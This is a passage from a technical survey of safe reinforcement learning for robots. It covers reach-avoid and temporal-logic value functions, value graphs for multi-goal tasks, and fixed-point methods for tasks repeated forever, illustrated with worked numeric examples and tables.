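where violation(x) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Where φ is low for the safest policy, RESPO mainly maximizes reward, with a multiplier on violations. Where φ is high, it mainly reduces violations. To measure violations it uses their discounted sum instead of the worst one, so that every improvement counts. The sum is zero exactly when the robot never violates a constraint, so it still identifies perfectly safe policies, although it gives no safety margin. To make the update for φ converge, RESPO multiplies φ(x′) by a discount factor, which understates distant dangers. With γ = 0.99, a certain crash 100 steps ahead gives φ = 0.37.

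In simulated environments with random outcomes, RESPO had the highest or second-highest reward among the safety methods. Methods that earned more also caused several times as many violations. In one task, where a robot must press the right buttons among moving obstacles, a method based on the worst violation earned slightly more reward but caused over three times as many violations. When Ganai and colleagues tested a variant of RESPO that used the worst violation instead of the sum of violations, violations rose sharply. They attribute this partly to the weaker signal and partly to the lack of any guarantee that the robot returns to safety after leaving it.

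RC-PPO, a method by So and colleagues, is for a robot that must reach a goal safely at the lowest total cost, such as energy. It adds two items to the state: a flag that records whether the robot has touched a hazard, and a budget that shrinks by the cost of each step. The robot succeeds if it is in the goal with the flag clear and the budget not below zero. This is a plain reach problem, where a state's score is the lowest of its scores on these three conditions. RC-PPO learns a policy for all starting budgets at once, then searches for the smallest budget with which the robot still succeeds. It does not need a weight to trade off cost against success.

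Its discounted equation has the horizon problem described earlier, which So and colleagues reduce by giving the goal a high score of 300. If states on the way score −100 and γ = 0.99, the value then has the right sign up to 137 steps from the goal, compared with 68 if the goal scored only 100.

On six simulated tasks, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best alternatives, with up to 57% lower cost. The constrained methods rarely reached the goal when they were rewarded only for arriving. RC-PPO had a goal score based on distance, so it is fairer to compare it with the other methods when they also got distance-based rewards. With those rewards, they reached the goal often, but at a higher cost. On a pendulum with a weak motor, RC-PPO swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. Its additional cost was 35, compared with 92 for RESPO, which had the next-lowest cost among the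 methods that reliably reached the goal.

So and colleagues also give an example in which no weight works. A robot starts at A or B with equal probability:

| Start and choice | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, left: goal 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A, right: goal 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B, left: goal 3 | 20 | 30 |
| B, right: no goal | 0 | 0 |

The lowest-cost policy that reaches a goal from both starts always goes left, at an average cost of 20. A learner that maximizes reward − w·cost goes left from A only if w is above 1, and left from B only if w is below 2/3, so no single w produces this policy. Capping the average cost at 20 also fails. A policy that always goes right from A, and goes left from B two times out of three, has the same average cost and a higher average reward (16.7 instead of 15), but it misses the goal in a third of the runs from B. (The paper gives this policy's average reward as 23.33,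 which leaves out a factor of one half.)

This argument depends on giving different goals different rewards. With a reward of 20 for each goal and w = 0.5, the weighted sum picks the right action from both starts. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the example. For the baseline, So and colleagues searched a grid of goal rewards, penalties for being outside the goal, and cost weights, and RC-PPO beat every combination of reach rate and cost that the search found.

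The two approaches can also be combined. Jiang and colleagues use their learned avoid value as the cost in a constrained problem and adjust the multiplier automatically. Their car reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than it did with the baseline methods. In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) use no multiplier and report that their method, with little or no tuning, outperforms multiplier methods.

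### When outcomes are random

When outcomes are random, the policy with the highest average score can be one that often fails, as in the earlier example of a gamble between 10 and −1. Reach-avoid methods can avoid this by maximizing the probability of success, as the automaton methods do.

For "q until r", the highest probability of success obeys the recursion

P(x) = 0 if q(x) < 0

P(x) = 1 if q(x) ≥ 0 and r(x) ≥ 0

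P(x) = maxₐ E[P(x′)] otherwise

and is its least solution. Suppose that at each step a robot reaches the goal with probability 0.1, crashes with probability 0.02, and otherwise stays where it is. Then P = 0.1 + 0.88·P, which gives P = 0.833.

This recursion and the one for φ work because each outcome is either 0 or 1. Either the present state settles the outcome, or it has no influence and only the average over the future matters. Scores with more than two levels do not have this property. So and colleagues assume a deterministic system, but their policy gradient needs a policy that chooses actions at random. They therefore define the value of a policy by the stochastic reachability equation:

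V(x) = E[max{r(x), V(x′)}]

This V can be lower than the expected best score. Suppose r is 0 now and −1 at the next step, and the robot then moves with equal probability to a state with r = 1 or one with r = −1 and stays there. The best score is 1 in half the runs and 0 in the other half, averaging 0.5. In the equation, the two final states have values 1 and −1, the middle state has their average, 0, and the first state has max{0, 0} = 0. The equation gives a lower value because it averages the good and bad endings before comparing them with the present score, even though the best score in a run that ends badly is still the initial 0.

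The average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, so the equation can underestimate the expected best score but never overestimates it. In RC-PPO, So and colleagues remove the underestimate after training by replacing the random policy with its most likely actions and training the value again. The underestimate remains if the system itself is random.

For the avoid value, the error has the opposite sign. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a form of the discounted safety equation for random systems that uses the average value of the next state. Without the discount or an opponent, the equation is V = min{q, maxₐ E[V(x′)]}. Suppose q is 0.5 now and the next state has value 2 or −1 with equal probability. The average is 0.5, so V = 0.5 and the state looks safe, even though the expected worst score is −0.25 and the robot crashes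 half the time.

Pan and colleagues instead look for values that are guaranteed never to exceed the probability of success. One is the recursion for P with a discount, in which v is 1 in the goal, 0 in the hazard and γ·E[v(x′)] elsewhere. It gives a signal only on arrival. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar value and states that, for a fixed policy, it is positive exactly where the undiscounted probability is positive. To get a denser signal, Pan and colleagues use

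V = min{q, max{r, γ·E[V(x′)]}}

where r is 1 in the goal and negative outside it, and q is 1 in safe states and −1 in the hazard. This is the sign-preserving reach-avoid equation with an average over the next states. They prove that wherever V is positive, the probability of success is at least V.

The bound can be far too low. If a robot is certain to succeed after 100 steps, V is only 0.37 with γ = 0.99. Pan and colleagues therefore divide V by the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. For the robot that reaches the goal with probability 0.1 per step and crashes with probability 0.02, the different quantities with γ = 0.99 are:

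| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| probability of success | 0.833 |
| discounted recursion | 0.769 |
| V | 0.615 |
| V after the correction | 0.667 |

The correction removes the effect of the discount on successful runs, but each crash also counts as −1 in V. The corrected value is therefore the probability of success minus the probability of a crash, 0.833 − 0.167. Pan and colleagues note that the corrected value is no longer a guaranteed bound, and they use it only to guide training.

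The algorithm minimizes cost wherever the estimated probability of success is above a chosen threshold, and raises that probability elsewhere. With 10% random noise on the actions of the running and one-legged robots, it had lower costs and higher success rates than RC-PPO and the constrained methods, even though RC-PPO trained for twice as many iterations. On the one-legged robot, a threshold of 0 produced a policy that hardly moved, because standing still has almost no cost. Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose sharply while the success rate barely improved.

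## Splitting a specification into a graph of simpler values

A robot could practise the parts of a long task one at a time if the value of the whole task could be computed from the values of the parts. The score of "φ and ψ" on a trajectory is the smaller of the two separate scores, but the value of "φ and ψ" is not always the smaller of the two values, because the best plan for φ may differ from the best plan for ψ. In a series of papers from 2025 and 2026, Sharpless and colleagues worked out how to split values exactly for a large class of specifications.

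### Why values do not split at "and"

Sharpless and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to canoe across a river without ever hitting a rock. The specification is F r ∧ G q, where r means "on the far bank" and q means "not on a rock". From the near bank, the canoeist can either stay put forever or cross and hit a rock on the way. If each condition scores 1 where it holds and −1 where it fails, the two plans compare as follows:

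| Plan | F r | G q | F r ∧ G q |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| cross | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| value (best plan) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each requirement alone has value 1, but together they have value −1. A planner that took the smaller of the two separate values would get 1 and send the canoeist into the rock. In general, a plan that serves both requirements cannot do better on either of them than the best plan for that requirement alone, so

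V[φ ∧ ψ] ≤ min{ V[φ], V[ψ] }

and the two sides are equal only if some single plan scores well enough on both.

Chen, Tam and colleagues ran into the same problem when working with sets of states and called it a control conflict. They resolved it by forbidding some controls, which can rule out plans that would have worked. The newer results avoid this by first rewriting the formula so that every remaining "and" joins quantities that depend only on the present state. The choice of plan doesn't affect those quantities, so it can't create a conflict between them.

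### Two requirements at once

The first exact results covered two pairs of requirements. Sharpless and colleagues call one of them, F r ∧ G q, the reach-always-avoid problem. It is stricter than "q until r" because the robot must also stay safe after it arrives.

To find its value, pick a moment τ at which to count the arrival. The trajectory's score for that choice is the smallest of three numbers: r at time τ, the worst q up to τ, and the worst q from τ onwards. The robot's actions after τ affect only the last of these, and the best it can make that number is the avoid value at the state it has reached. Write A for the avoid value. The problem is then an ordinary reach-avoid problem with a new target:

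V[F r ∧ G q] = V[q U r̃], where r̃ = min{r, A}

An arrival counts only as much as the robot's ability to stay safe from there. The proof depends on splicing plans together. Choosing a plan, a moment τ and then a fresh plan for everything after τ gives the same set of trajectories as choosing one long plan and a moment τ. Sharpless and colleagues prove this for deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. The Bellman equation is

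V = min{ q, max{ min{r, A}, V+ } }

For the canoe, the far bank has r = 1 and A = 1, so the new target scores 1 there. But every route to the bank passes a rock with q = −1, so the outer minimum caps the value at −1.

The row of seven cells from the earlier section, where the robot hops one or two cells to the right, gives a fuller check.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
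| r | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | 4 | −3 |
| avoid value A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| new target min{r, A} | −2 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| reach-always-avoid value | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| smaller of reach and avoid values | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −3 |

In cell 2, where the reach-avoid value was 1, the reach-always-avoid value is −1 because the hazard ahead now counts too. In cell 5, the exact value is −2, which the robot gets by landing in cell 6. The smaller of the two separate values there is 1, and the restriction of Chen, Tam and colleagues gives −3. Both −2 and −3 are negative and so indicate a violation, but only the exact value identifies the plan with the smallest violation.

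The second pair is F r₁ ∧ F r₂, which Sharpless and colleagues call reach-reach. The robot must visit two goals in either order. Write R₁ and R₂ for the reach values of the two goals. The problem is a single reach problem with the target

r̃ = max{ min{r₁, R₂}, min{r₂, R₁} }

To see why, take any trajectory and find the moment when it scores best on each goal. Suppose the best moment for goal 1 comes first. The robot scores r₁ at that moment, and its best visit to goal 2 is still ahead, so it can score at most R₂ on goal 2. The new target r̃ at that state is therefore at least as high as the trajectory's score. Conversely, a robot that reaches any state can count one goal there and then follow the best plan for the other, so it can score at least that state's r̃.

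Suppose the two goals lie at the ends of two corridors that the robot cannot leave once it enters. At the fork, R₁ and R₂ are both 1. At the end of the first corridor, r₁ = 1 but R₂ = −1, and at the end of the second, r₂ = 1 but R₁ = −1. The new target is −1 everywhere, so the value is too.

### Where the maximum can move inside a formula

A value is a maximum over plans, so splitting it means moving that maximum from the outside of the formula to its parts. In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless and colleagues identify four rules that do this exactly. In these rules, v[φ] denotes a new basic condition whose score in a state is the value of φ there. The right-hand column gives the reason for each rule.

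| Formula | Its value | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| φ ∨ ψ | max{V[φ], V[ψ]} | the robot chooses which one to satisfy |
| φ U ψ | V[φ U v[ψ]] | from the arrival on, only ψ matters, so the robot can start a new plan |
| X φ | the highest V[φ] among the next states | the first action only selects the state from which φ starts |
| c ∧ φ, if no action can change the score of c | min{c, V[φ]} | c is the same number for every plan |

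The last rule is the only one for "and". It applies only to a condition on the present state, such as "the robot is in the goal now", because the robot's actions can't change its current state.

The rule for "until" allows only the right-hand side to be replaced by its value. Suppose a robot can go from S to A or B, from B only to A, and can never leave A. Condition a holds only in A, and b only in B. The specification (X a) U b requires that, at every moment up to the arrival at B, a holds one step later. If we replaced X a by its value, going from S to B would appear to succeed, since the robot could move to A next from either state. But a robot that goes from S to B has not moved to A, so it violates the specification at the first step. The replacement fails because the left-hand side has to hold at many moments along a single trajectory, while values computed separately at each moment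 can be based on different plans.

"Always" causes the same difficulty when it encloses another temporal operator, so tasks that repeat forever need their own equation. Because "not" turns a maximum over plans into a minimum, the method, like earlier ones, first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to basic conditions.

The rule for "until" is enough to solve some useful tasks. FG q, "eventually q holds forever", becomes a reach problem whose target is the avoid value of q. In the seven-cell example, its value is 1 everywhere because the robot can always get to cell 7 and stay there. For goals in a fixed order, the same rule leads to the backward method of Chen, Li and Yin, which needs N values for N goals.

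### Any number of goals in any order

The main theorem of Sharpless and colleagues covers N tasks of the form "qᵢ until rᵢ" and a condition q that must always hold. The robot may complete the tasks in any order. Each qᵢ must hold only until its own rᵢ is achieved, so a specification can combine "stay out of the laboratory until you have a badge" with "never touch a wall".

Write p for the whole specification and p₋ᵢ for what remains of it after task i is complete. The theorem states that V[p] is the value of a single reach-avoid problem, q̃ U r̃, with

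q̃ = min{ q, q₁, …, q_N }

r̃ = the largest, over all i, of min{ rᵢ, V[p₋ᵢ] }

The proof first uses logic alone, without considering plans, to rewrite the conjunction of N untils as a single until. On any trajectory that satisfies p, some goal rᵢ is reached first. Until then no task is complete, so q and all the conditions q₁ to q_N must hold. From then on, the trajectory must satisfy p₋ᵢ. The right-hand side of the single until is therefore an "or" over the possible first goals. The rule for "until" then moves the maximum over plans to this right-hand side, the rule for "or" moves it to each possible first goal, and the rule for "and" moves it past rᵢ, which the present state determines.

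With N = 1, p₋₁ is G q, and if q₁ imposes no condition, the theorem reduces to the reach-always-avoid result. With N = 2 and no safety conditions, it gives the reach-reach result. In the formula for one remaining goal, an appendix to the February 2026 version omits q from the conditions on the way, but the later version includes it. Without q, the formula would give the canoe a value of 1, since only the rock on the way makes the crossing fail.

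Each V[p₋ᵢ] is the value of the same kind of specification with one fewer task, so the theorem applies to it too. Applying the theorem repeatedly gives a value graph, in which each node is a reach-avoid or avoid problem and each link means that one value is part of another's target.

### Three goals worked by hand

A robot starts in a hall, S. From there it can enter room A or room B. It can move between the two rooms, and from either one it can leave through exit C, which locks behind it. It has three tasks:

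1. inspect room A (F r₁)
2. collect a badge in room B before entering room A (q U r₂)
3. leave through the exit (F r₃)

Let r₁ be 3 in A, r₂ be 2 in B and r₃ be 1 in C, where each is −1 everywhere else. The condition q, "not in room A", scores −1 in A and 4 elsewhere. V₁₃ is the value of doing tasks 1 and 3, and the other subscripts follow the same pattern. The table lists the seven values in an order in which they can be solved.

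| Value | Target | Safety condition | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | r₁ | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| V₂ | r₂ | q | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| V₃ | r₃ | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V₁₂ | max{min{r₁, V₂}, min{r₂, V₁}} | q | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| V₁₃ | max{min{r₁, V₃}, min{r₃, V₁}} | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| V₂₃ | max{min{r₂, V₃}, min{r₃, V₂}} | q | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| V₁₂₃ | max{min{r₁, V₂₃}, min{r₂, V₁₃}, min{r₃, V₁₂}} | q | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

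The three single tasks do not depend on each other, so an engineer can solve them in any order or in parallel. Solving each pair then requires the values of its two single tasks, and solving the full task requires the values of all three pairs.

In the last row, the target for the full task is −1 in room A, because a robot in A without a badge has already broken the rule for task 2. It is also −1 at the exit, because a robot that has left can no longer do the first two tasks. In room B the target is min{r₂, V₁₃} = min{2, 1} = 1, so the robot should go to B first. From there it follows V₁₃ to A and then V₃ to the exit. The order B, A, C comes from the comparisons inside the targets, so nobody has to specify it. The final value, 1, is the margin of the weakest part of the plan, the arrival at the exit.

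Now suppose the door from B to A is locked. Each task on its own is still possible from the hall, with values 3, 2 and 1 as before. But V₁ and V₁₃ fall to −1 in room B, because from there the robot can only leave through the exit. The target for the full task is then −1 everywhere, so V₁₂₃ in the hall falls from 1 to −1, even though the smallest of the three separate values is still 1.

Each value in such a graph can use the discounted reach-avoid equation of Hsu and colleagues, as Sharpless and colleagues do for this class of tasks. The horizon problem from the earlier section then applies to the whole remaining task, not to each part separately. Suppose a robot must reach three goals in a fixed order, with 30 steps from the start to the first goal and 30 steps between goals. Each goal scores 1 inside and −1 outside, and γ = 0.99. Each goal has a value of 0.48 from 30 steps away, so each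 leg looks feasible. But the value of each leg caps the target of the leg before it, so the discount accumulates over all 90 steps. The value at the start is 2γ⁹⁰ − 1 = −0.19, which wrongly indicates failure. Splitting the task gives the robot shorter parts to practise, but a discount factor that is large enough for every leg may still be too small for the whole task.

### Does this avoid automata?

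Each non-empty set of unfinished tasks needs its own value, so N tasks need 2^N − 1 values. If the specification also has an "always q" requirement that still applies after the tasks are finished, its avoid value brings the total to 2^N. For ten tasks without such a requirement, solving each set's value once and reusing it takes 1,023 solutions, while solving it again every time the set comes up in the recursion would take about 6.2 million.

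Sharpless and colleagues mention cumbersome automata as one motivation for their approach. Yet an automaton for N unordered goals and a safety condition has 2^N + 1 states, almost the same number. The two structures in fact match nearly node for node. The automaton for "reach A and B in either order, and never touch C" had five states, and the value graph for the same formula has four values:

| Automaton state | Value in the graph |
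|---|---|
| nothing yet | V[F A ∧ F B ∧ G ¬C] |
| A done | V[F B ∧ G ¬C] |
| B done | V[F A ∧ G ¬C] |
| both done | V[G ¬C] |
| failed | none: the minimum with q records the failure |

For this class of tasks, the value graph does not remove the exponential growth. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge this, compare the growth to that of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), and call it fundamental. They suggest keeping only part of the graph, but leave this for future work. If the remaining values are exact, dropping a possible first goal can lower a value but never raise it, because it removes a term from a maximum. In the example with the badge, an engineer who kept only the order B, A, C would need three values and lose nothing, but one who kept only orders that start with A would find no plan.

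The main difference is that an automaton uses a yes-or-no test for whether the robot is in A, so someone has to fix the threshold in advance, while the value graph in effect handles every threshold together. For a formula without "not", the value is at least c exactly where the robot can satisfy the specification with each condition r ≥ 0 replaced by r ≥ c. If the robot clips the edge of a goal, but a later visit would give a larger margin and the other tasks allow it, the maximum selects the later visit, whereas the automaton moves on at the first contact.

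With these graded scores, the choice of scale matters, because the target min{r₁, V₂} compares scores for different conditions, which may be in different units. If r₁ is in metres and r₂ in centimetres, the margin for goal 1 will usually be the smaller number and so determine the plan. Multiplying one score by a positive number can change which plan is best, but it never changes whether the specification can be satisfied. Sharpless and colleagues treat this as a useful freedom, but their experiments mostly used conditions with only two levels, so they provide little evidence about the benefit of graded scores.

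The engineer can also reuse values across specifications, because each value depends only on the tasks that remain. If a different third task replaces the exit in the example, V₁, V₂ and V₁₂ stay valid and only the other four values change. An automaton's value functions can in principle be reused in the same way, since what happens after "A done" does not depend on what A was. But the automaton methods described earlier mostly train on a whole formula, while the value graph makes the shared parts explicit.

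Automata still have an advantage when outcomes are random. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to A or to B, and the task is to reach either one. The robot always succeeds, so the expected score is 1. But the expected score for reaching A alone is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and the same is true for B, so the rule for "or" would give 0. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that all their equalities become inequalities when scores are averaged over random outcomes. Automaton methods work directly with probabilities of success and do not need these rules.

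### Which formulas the results cover

In the February 2026 version, Sharpless and colleagues combine their results into one theorem for specifications with three parts:

- tasks "qᵢ until rᵢ", each to be completed once, in any order
- tasks "qⱼ until rⱼ" inside an "always"
- a condition q that must always hold

Because "always (q until r)" means "r infinitely often, and q always", the middle part is a list of places to visit repeatedly, plus further safety conditions. The robot first completes the one-time tasks while respecting all the permanent safety conditions. Each completed task removes one "until" from the formula. When none are left, only the repeated part remains, and its values depend on each other in a loop. With N one-time tasks and M places to revisit, the graph has 2^N − 1 values that do not form loops, plus a loop of M values.

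The rules also extend to some formulas outside this class. One specification from the same work is for herding: the herd must pass through one region and then another, it must eventually stay at a target forever, and nobody may ever collide. As a formula this is

F(r₀ ∧ F r₁) ∧ FG h ∧ G s

where h means "at the target" and s means "no collision". At any moment the herd still has both regions ahead of it, or only the second, or neither, and its final stay at the target has either begun or not. This gives six combinations and six values. The simplest is the avoid value V[G(h ∧ s)], for a herd that only has to stay where it is. At the top of the graph, the whole specification is a reach-avoid problem with safety condition s and the target

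max{ min{ r₀, V[F r₁ ∧ FG h ∧ G s] }, V[F(r₀ ∧ F r₁) ∧ G(h ∧ s)] }

The first term covers a herd that enters the first region before starting its final stay at the target. The second covers a herd that has already started its final stay and still has to visit both regions. If the target lies away from the two regions, the second term is always negative, so an engineer can drop that branch.

Doing these rewrites by hand soon becomes impractical, so Sharpless and colleagues wrote a tool called valtr. It parses a formula into a tree and applies standard equivalences until the tree has a form that the theorems cover. It then applies the theorems repeatedly and removes duplicates. The output is a graph whose nodes are basic conditions, negations, minima, maxima and values, with special nodes for the loops. Apart from the loops, the values are ordered so that each comes after the ones it depends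 on, and a program can solve them one after another. In Sharpless and colleagues' example with two goals and a wall, the graph has one avoid value and three reach-avoid values.

The three-part theorem does not cover all of LTL. No combination of the three parts can express Pnueli's "every request gets an answer", G(request → F answer), which is a short and common formula. A run with no requests satisfies it, and so does a run with infinitely many requests and answers, but a single unanswered request violates it. The value graph gives exact margins for many robot tasks, and automata can handle the formulas it misses because they cover all of LTL.

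### Specifications with fixed times

All the results so far concern tasks with no deadline. Hirsch and colleagues extend the method to some specifications with time windows, such as "be at the charger at some moment between second 10 and second 15". They use a more general building block, the generalised reach-avoid task. It adds a final score ℓ to the reach-avoid problem. By a fixed time T, the robot must do one of two things:

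- reach r at some moment, with q holding until then
- be where ℓ is positive at time T, with q holding throughout

The score of a trajectory is the larger of its scores for the two options. To chain two tasks, the engineer uses the value of the later task as the final score of the earlier one. Suppose a robot must stay inside a building for 10 seconds and then reach a charger between second 10 and second 15. The engineer first solves the reach problem for the last five seconds. Its value at second 10 measures how well the robot can reach the charger from each position. This value becomes ℓ for the first ten seconds, when q means "inside the building" and there is no other target.

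This step requires the earlier task to end and the later one to begin at a fixed time known in advance. The later task can be almost any kind, and the method still works against an opponent, because neither side can influence when the hand-over happens.

Setting ℓ equal to q at time T gives the task "reach r safely, or stay safe until the deadline". Against an opponent, solving the two halves separately and taking the larger value can give the wrong answer, as in the earlier example where the opponent can push the point either way. The generalised task gives the correct value because it treats both halves as one problem.

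Hirsch and colleagues also use the final score to explain why the reach-avoid equation has many solutions. They prove that every sufficiently regular solution of the continuous equation is the value of a generalised reach-avoid task for some choice of ℓ. Likewise, in the discrete example, each number that solves the equation in cell 7 is the correct value for a robot that receives that number as its final score.

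### Specifications with an opponent

The rule for "until" can fail when wind or another vehicle works against the robot. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) gives an example in which the controller has no influence. A point starts at 0 on a line, and the opponent sets its velocity to any value between −1 and 1. The point must visit goal 1 and later goal 2, without touching an obstacle between the two visits.

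| Region | Positions | Times |
|---|---|---|
| goal 1, first chance | below 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
| obstacle | 1.5 and below | 2 to 3 |
| goal 1, second chance | below 2.75 | 3 to 4 |
| goal 2 | everywhere | 4 to 5 |

The point completes this task whatever the opponent does. Just after time 1 it is at most slightly beyond 1, so it is inside goal 1. If it then misses the obstacle, that visit counts. If it hits the obstacle, it is at 1.5 or below at some time between 2 and 3, so just after time 3 it is still below 2.75. It then visits goal 1 a second time, and this visit counts instead because it comes after the obstacle.

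The decomposition nevertheless gives a negative value. Under it, a visit to goal 1 counts only if the rest of the task is guaranteed from there. At the first chance to visit goal 1, the rest is not guaranteed, because the opponent can still push the point into the obstacle. And if the opponent moves right at full speed, the point is beyond 2.75 by time 3 and gets no second chance to visit. It becomes clear only afterwards which visit should count. A controller without an opponent does not have this problem, because it can plan the entire trajectory in advance.

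Hirsch and colleagues rule out such cases with a monotonicity condition, which requires that the combined task "obey the constraint until time s, then do the rest" never become easier as s gets later. The earliest good visit is then always at least as useful as any later one, so choosing between them doesn't require hindsight. The example violates this condition because waiting until the obstacle has gone makes the rest of the task easier.

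Under this condition they prove that the value of the combined task is again a reach-avoid value with target min{r, value of the rest}. They work in continuous time with a deadline and show that the condition holds for three kinds of task:

- **Reach-always-avoid.** The safety condition is the same before and after the arrival, so the choice of s makes no difference.
- **Goals in a fixed order.** The safety conditions may stay the same or become looser after each goal, but they may not become stricter.
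- **Goals in any order.** All the goals share one safety condition and one deadline, and a later start leaves less time for the remaining goals.

When the goals can be reached in any order, their algorithm solves all the single goals first, then the pairs, then the triples, as in the worked example. It also needs 2^N − 1 values. But unlike the result without an opponent, this result for unordered goals doesn't let each task have its own condition qᵢ. It therefore wouldn't cover the example with rooms A and B, where the badge rule applies only to task 2.

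## Tasks that must be repeated forever

Each time the robot finishes a task, the value graph moves to a simpler specification. A delivery robot that has to keep returning to its depot never finishes, so its specification never gets simpler, and the value of that specification has to be defined in terms of itself.

Let r be at least 0 when the robot is at the depot and negative elsewhere. "Always eventually r", or GF r, requires the robot to keep returning to the depot but lets it leave between visits, while "eventually always r", or FG r, requires it to eventually stay there forever. Suppose r starts at 3 and then alternates between −1 and 2 forever. GF r scores 2, the highest value that r keeps returning to, and FG r scores −1, the lowest. The initial 3 affects neither score because it occurs only once.

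As before, FG r reduces to a reach problem whose target is the avoid value of r. The same approach fails for GF r. Replacing "eventually r" with its reach value would only require that the robot always be able to reach the depot, and a robot could satisfy that by waiting outside the open door forever.

Combining the two needs no further theory because, as So and colleagues point out, "eventually always p, and always eventually r" is equivalent to "eventually, always (p until r)". This is a reach problem whose target is the value of "always (p until r)", which is the only new value to find.

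### A value defined in terms of itself

Sharpless and colleagues start from an equivalence between formulas:

G(q U r) = q U (r ∧ X G(q U r))

On the right, the trajectory has to reach r safely and then, from the next step on, satisfy the whole formula again. The two sides agree because a trajectory that visits r infinitely often still does so after its first visit, and adding one safe trip to the front of such a trajectory gives another one. The rules for "until", "and" and "next" then give the value:

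V = V[q U r̃], where r̃ = min{r, V+}

An arrival at the depot counts only as much as the robot's ability to continue the task from there.

Putting this target into the one-step reach-avoid equation gives V = min{q, max{min{r, V+}, V+}}. The inner maximum is always V+, so the equation reduces to V = min{q, V+}. This is the avoid equation, and the depot has dropped out of it. To keep the depot in, we have to separate the two roles of V. Write C for the value of continuing after an arrival, and V for the value of getting to the next arrival:

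V = min{q, max{min{r, C+}, V+}}

For a fixed C this is an ordinary reach-avoid equation, and its correct solution is the least one. The whole task also requires C and V to be equal, and the correct C is the greatest function for which this holds. The table shows what goes wrong with other choices. Scores lie between −1 and 1, with r = 1 in the depot, r = −1 elsewhere and q = 1 everywhere.

| Solutions chosen | Robot that enters the depot every second step | Robot parked outside forever |
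|---|---|---|
| greatest C, least V (correct) | 1 | −1 |
| greatest C, greatest V | 1 | 1 |
| least C, least V | −1 | −1 |

Taking the greatest V counts an arrival that the parked robot never makes. No arrival counts with the least C, because the equation initially assumes that the robot can't continue afterwards. Every constant from −1 to 1 satisfies the recursion for the robot that enters every second step, so the recursion alone does not determine the value.

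Logicians use the same nesting for sets of states. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) gives the formula for games on finite graphs in which a player must visit a goal set infinitely often, which is the Büchi condition used in the automaton methods. The formula is a least fixed point nested inside a greatest fixed point. For "eventually always", the least fixed point is the outer one. Solving either kind of game on a graph with n nodes takes at most on the order of n² set operations.

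### One more visit each round

For a finite domain, the standard way to find a greatest fixed point is to start from the set of everything and shrink it until it stops changing, as *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) recalls. To find a least fixed point, one starts from the empty set and lets it grow. In the appendix to their February preprint, Sharpless and colleagues do the same with scores. They start from V₀ = ∞ at every state and repeat

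Vₖ₊₁ = V[q U min{r, Vₖ+}]

Each round solves a complete reach-avoid problem from its own correct starting guess. After k rounds, Vₖ is the best score for reaching r at least k times, with q holding until the last of those visits.

Suppose there are no hazards, and a robot can drive back and forth between a hub, with r = 2, and a street, with r = −1. From the street it can also enter a loading bay with r = 6, but the bay's only exit leads to a locked yard with r = −3, where the robot stays forever.

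| Round | Hub | Street | Loading bay | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −3 | −3 |

The loading bay is the best choice for a single visit, but in the second round, arriving there scores min{6, −3} = −3, because the robot cannot make another good visit. The hub scores min{2, 6} = 2. The third round changes nothing, so these are the true values.

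The values can only fall from one round to the next and never drop below the true value. So a negative value in any round means the task is impossible from that state, while a positive value shows only that the robot can make as many visits as there have been rounds. With finitely many states, the procedure reaches the true value. Sharpless and colleagues prove this by following the set of states whose value is above a given threshold. This set can only shrink, so it stops changing after finitely many rounds, and from every state left in it the robot can always make another visit.

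If m states have r ≥ 0, then m + 1 rounds are enough to determine whether the task is possible. A robot that visits these states m + 1 times must visit one of them twice, and it can repeat the trip between those two visits forever. In a system with N states, N + 1 rounds give the exact value everywhere.

Convergence can also fail with infinitely many states, although the preprint claims that it holds if the robot has finitely many actions, or a compact set of actions with continuous dynamics. Suppose that at each step a robot can either wait or enter a corridor, and that the corridor it enters after waiting n steps has n depots and a dead end. For every k, the robot can wait k steps and then make k visits, so its value stays at 1 in every round. But no trajectory visits a depot infinitely often, because a robot that waits forever makes no visits and a robot that enters a corridor makes finitely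 many. The proof for finitely many actions finds an infinite path along which k visits remain possible for every k, but in this example the robot on that path waits forever and never visits a depot.

*Solving Stochastic Büchi Games on Infinite Arenas with a Finite Attractor* (2012) covers the general theory. A countable sequence of rounds reaches the fixed point if the update satisfies a continuity condition. Otherwise, the iteration may need more rounds after the infinite sequence, so the rounds are numbered by ordinals. In the corridor example, one more round gives the correct value of −1, because every corridor state already has the value −1 by then. The iteration can also fail to finish in programs with unbounded variables. *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* (2023) gives such a game, on which the standard method runs forever, and solves it by shortcutting the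 repeated steps of the inner computation.

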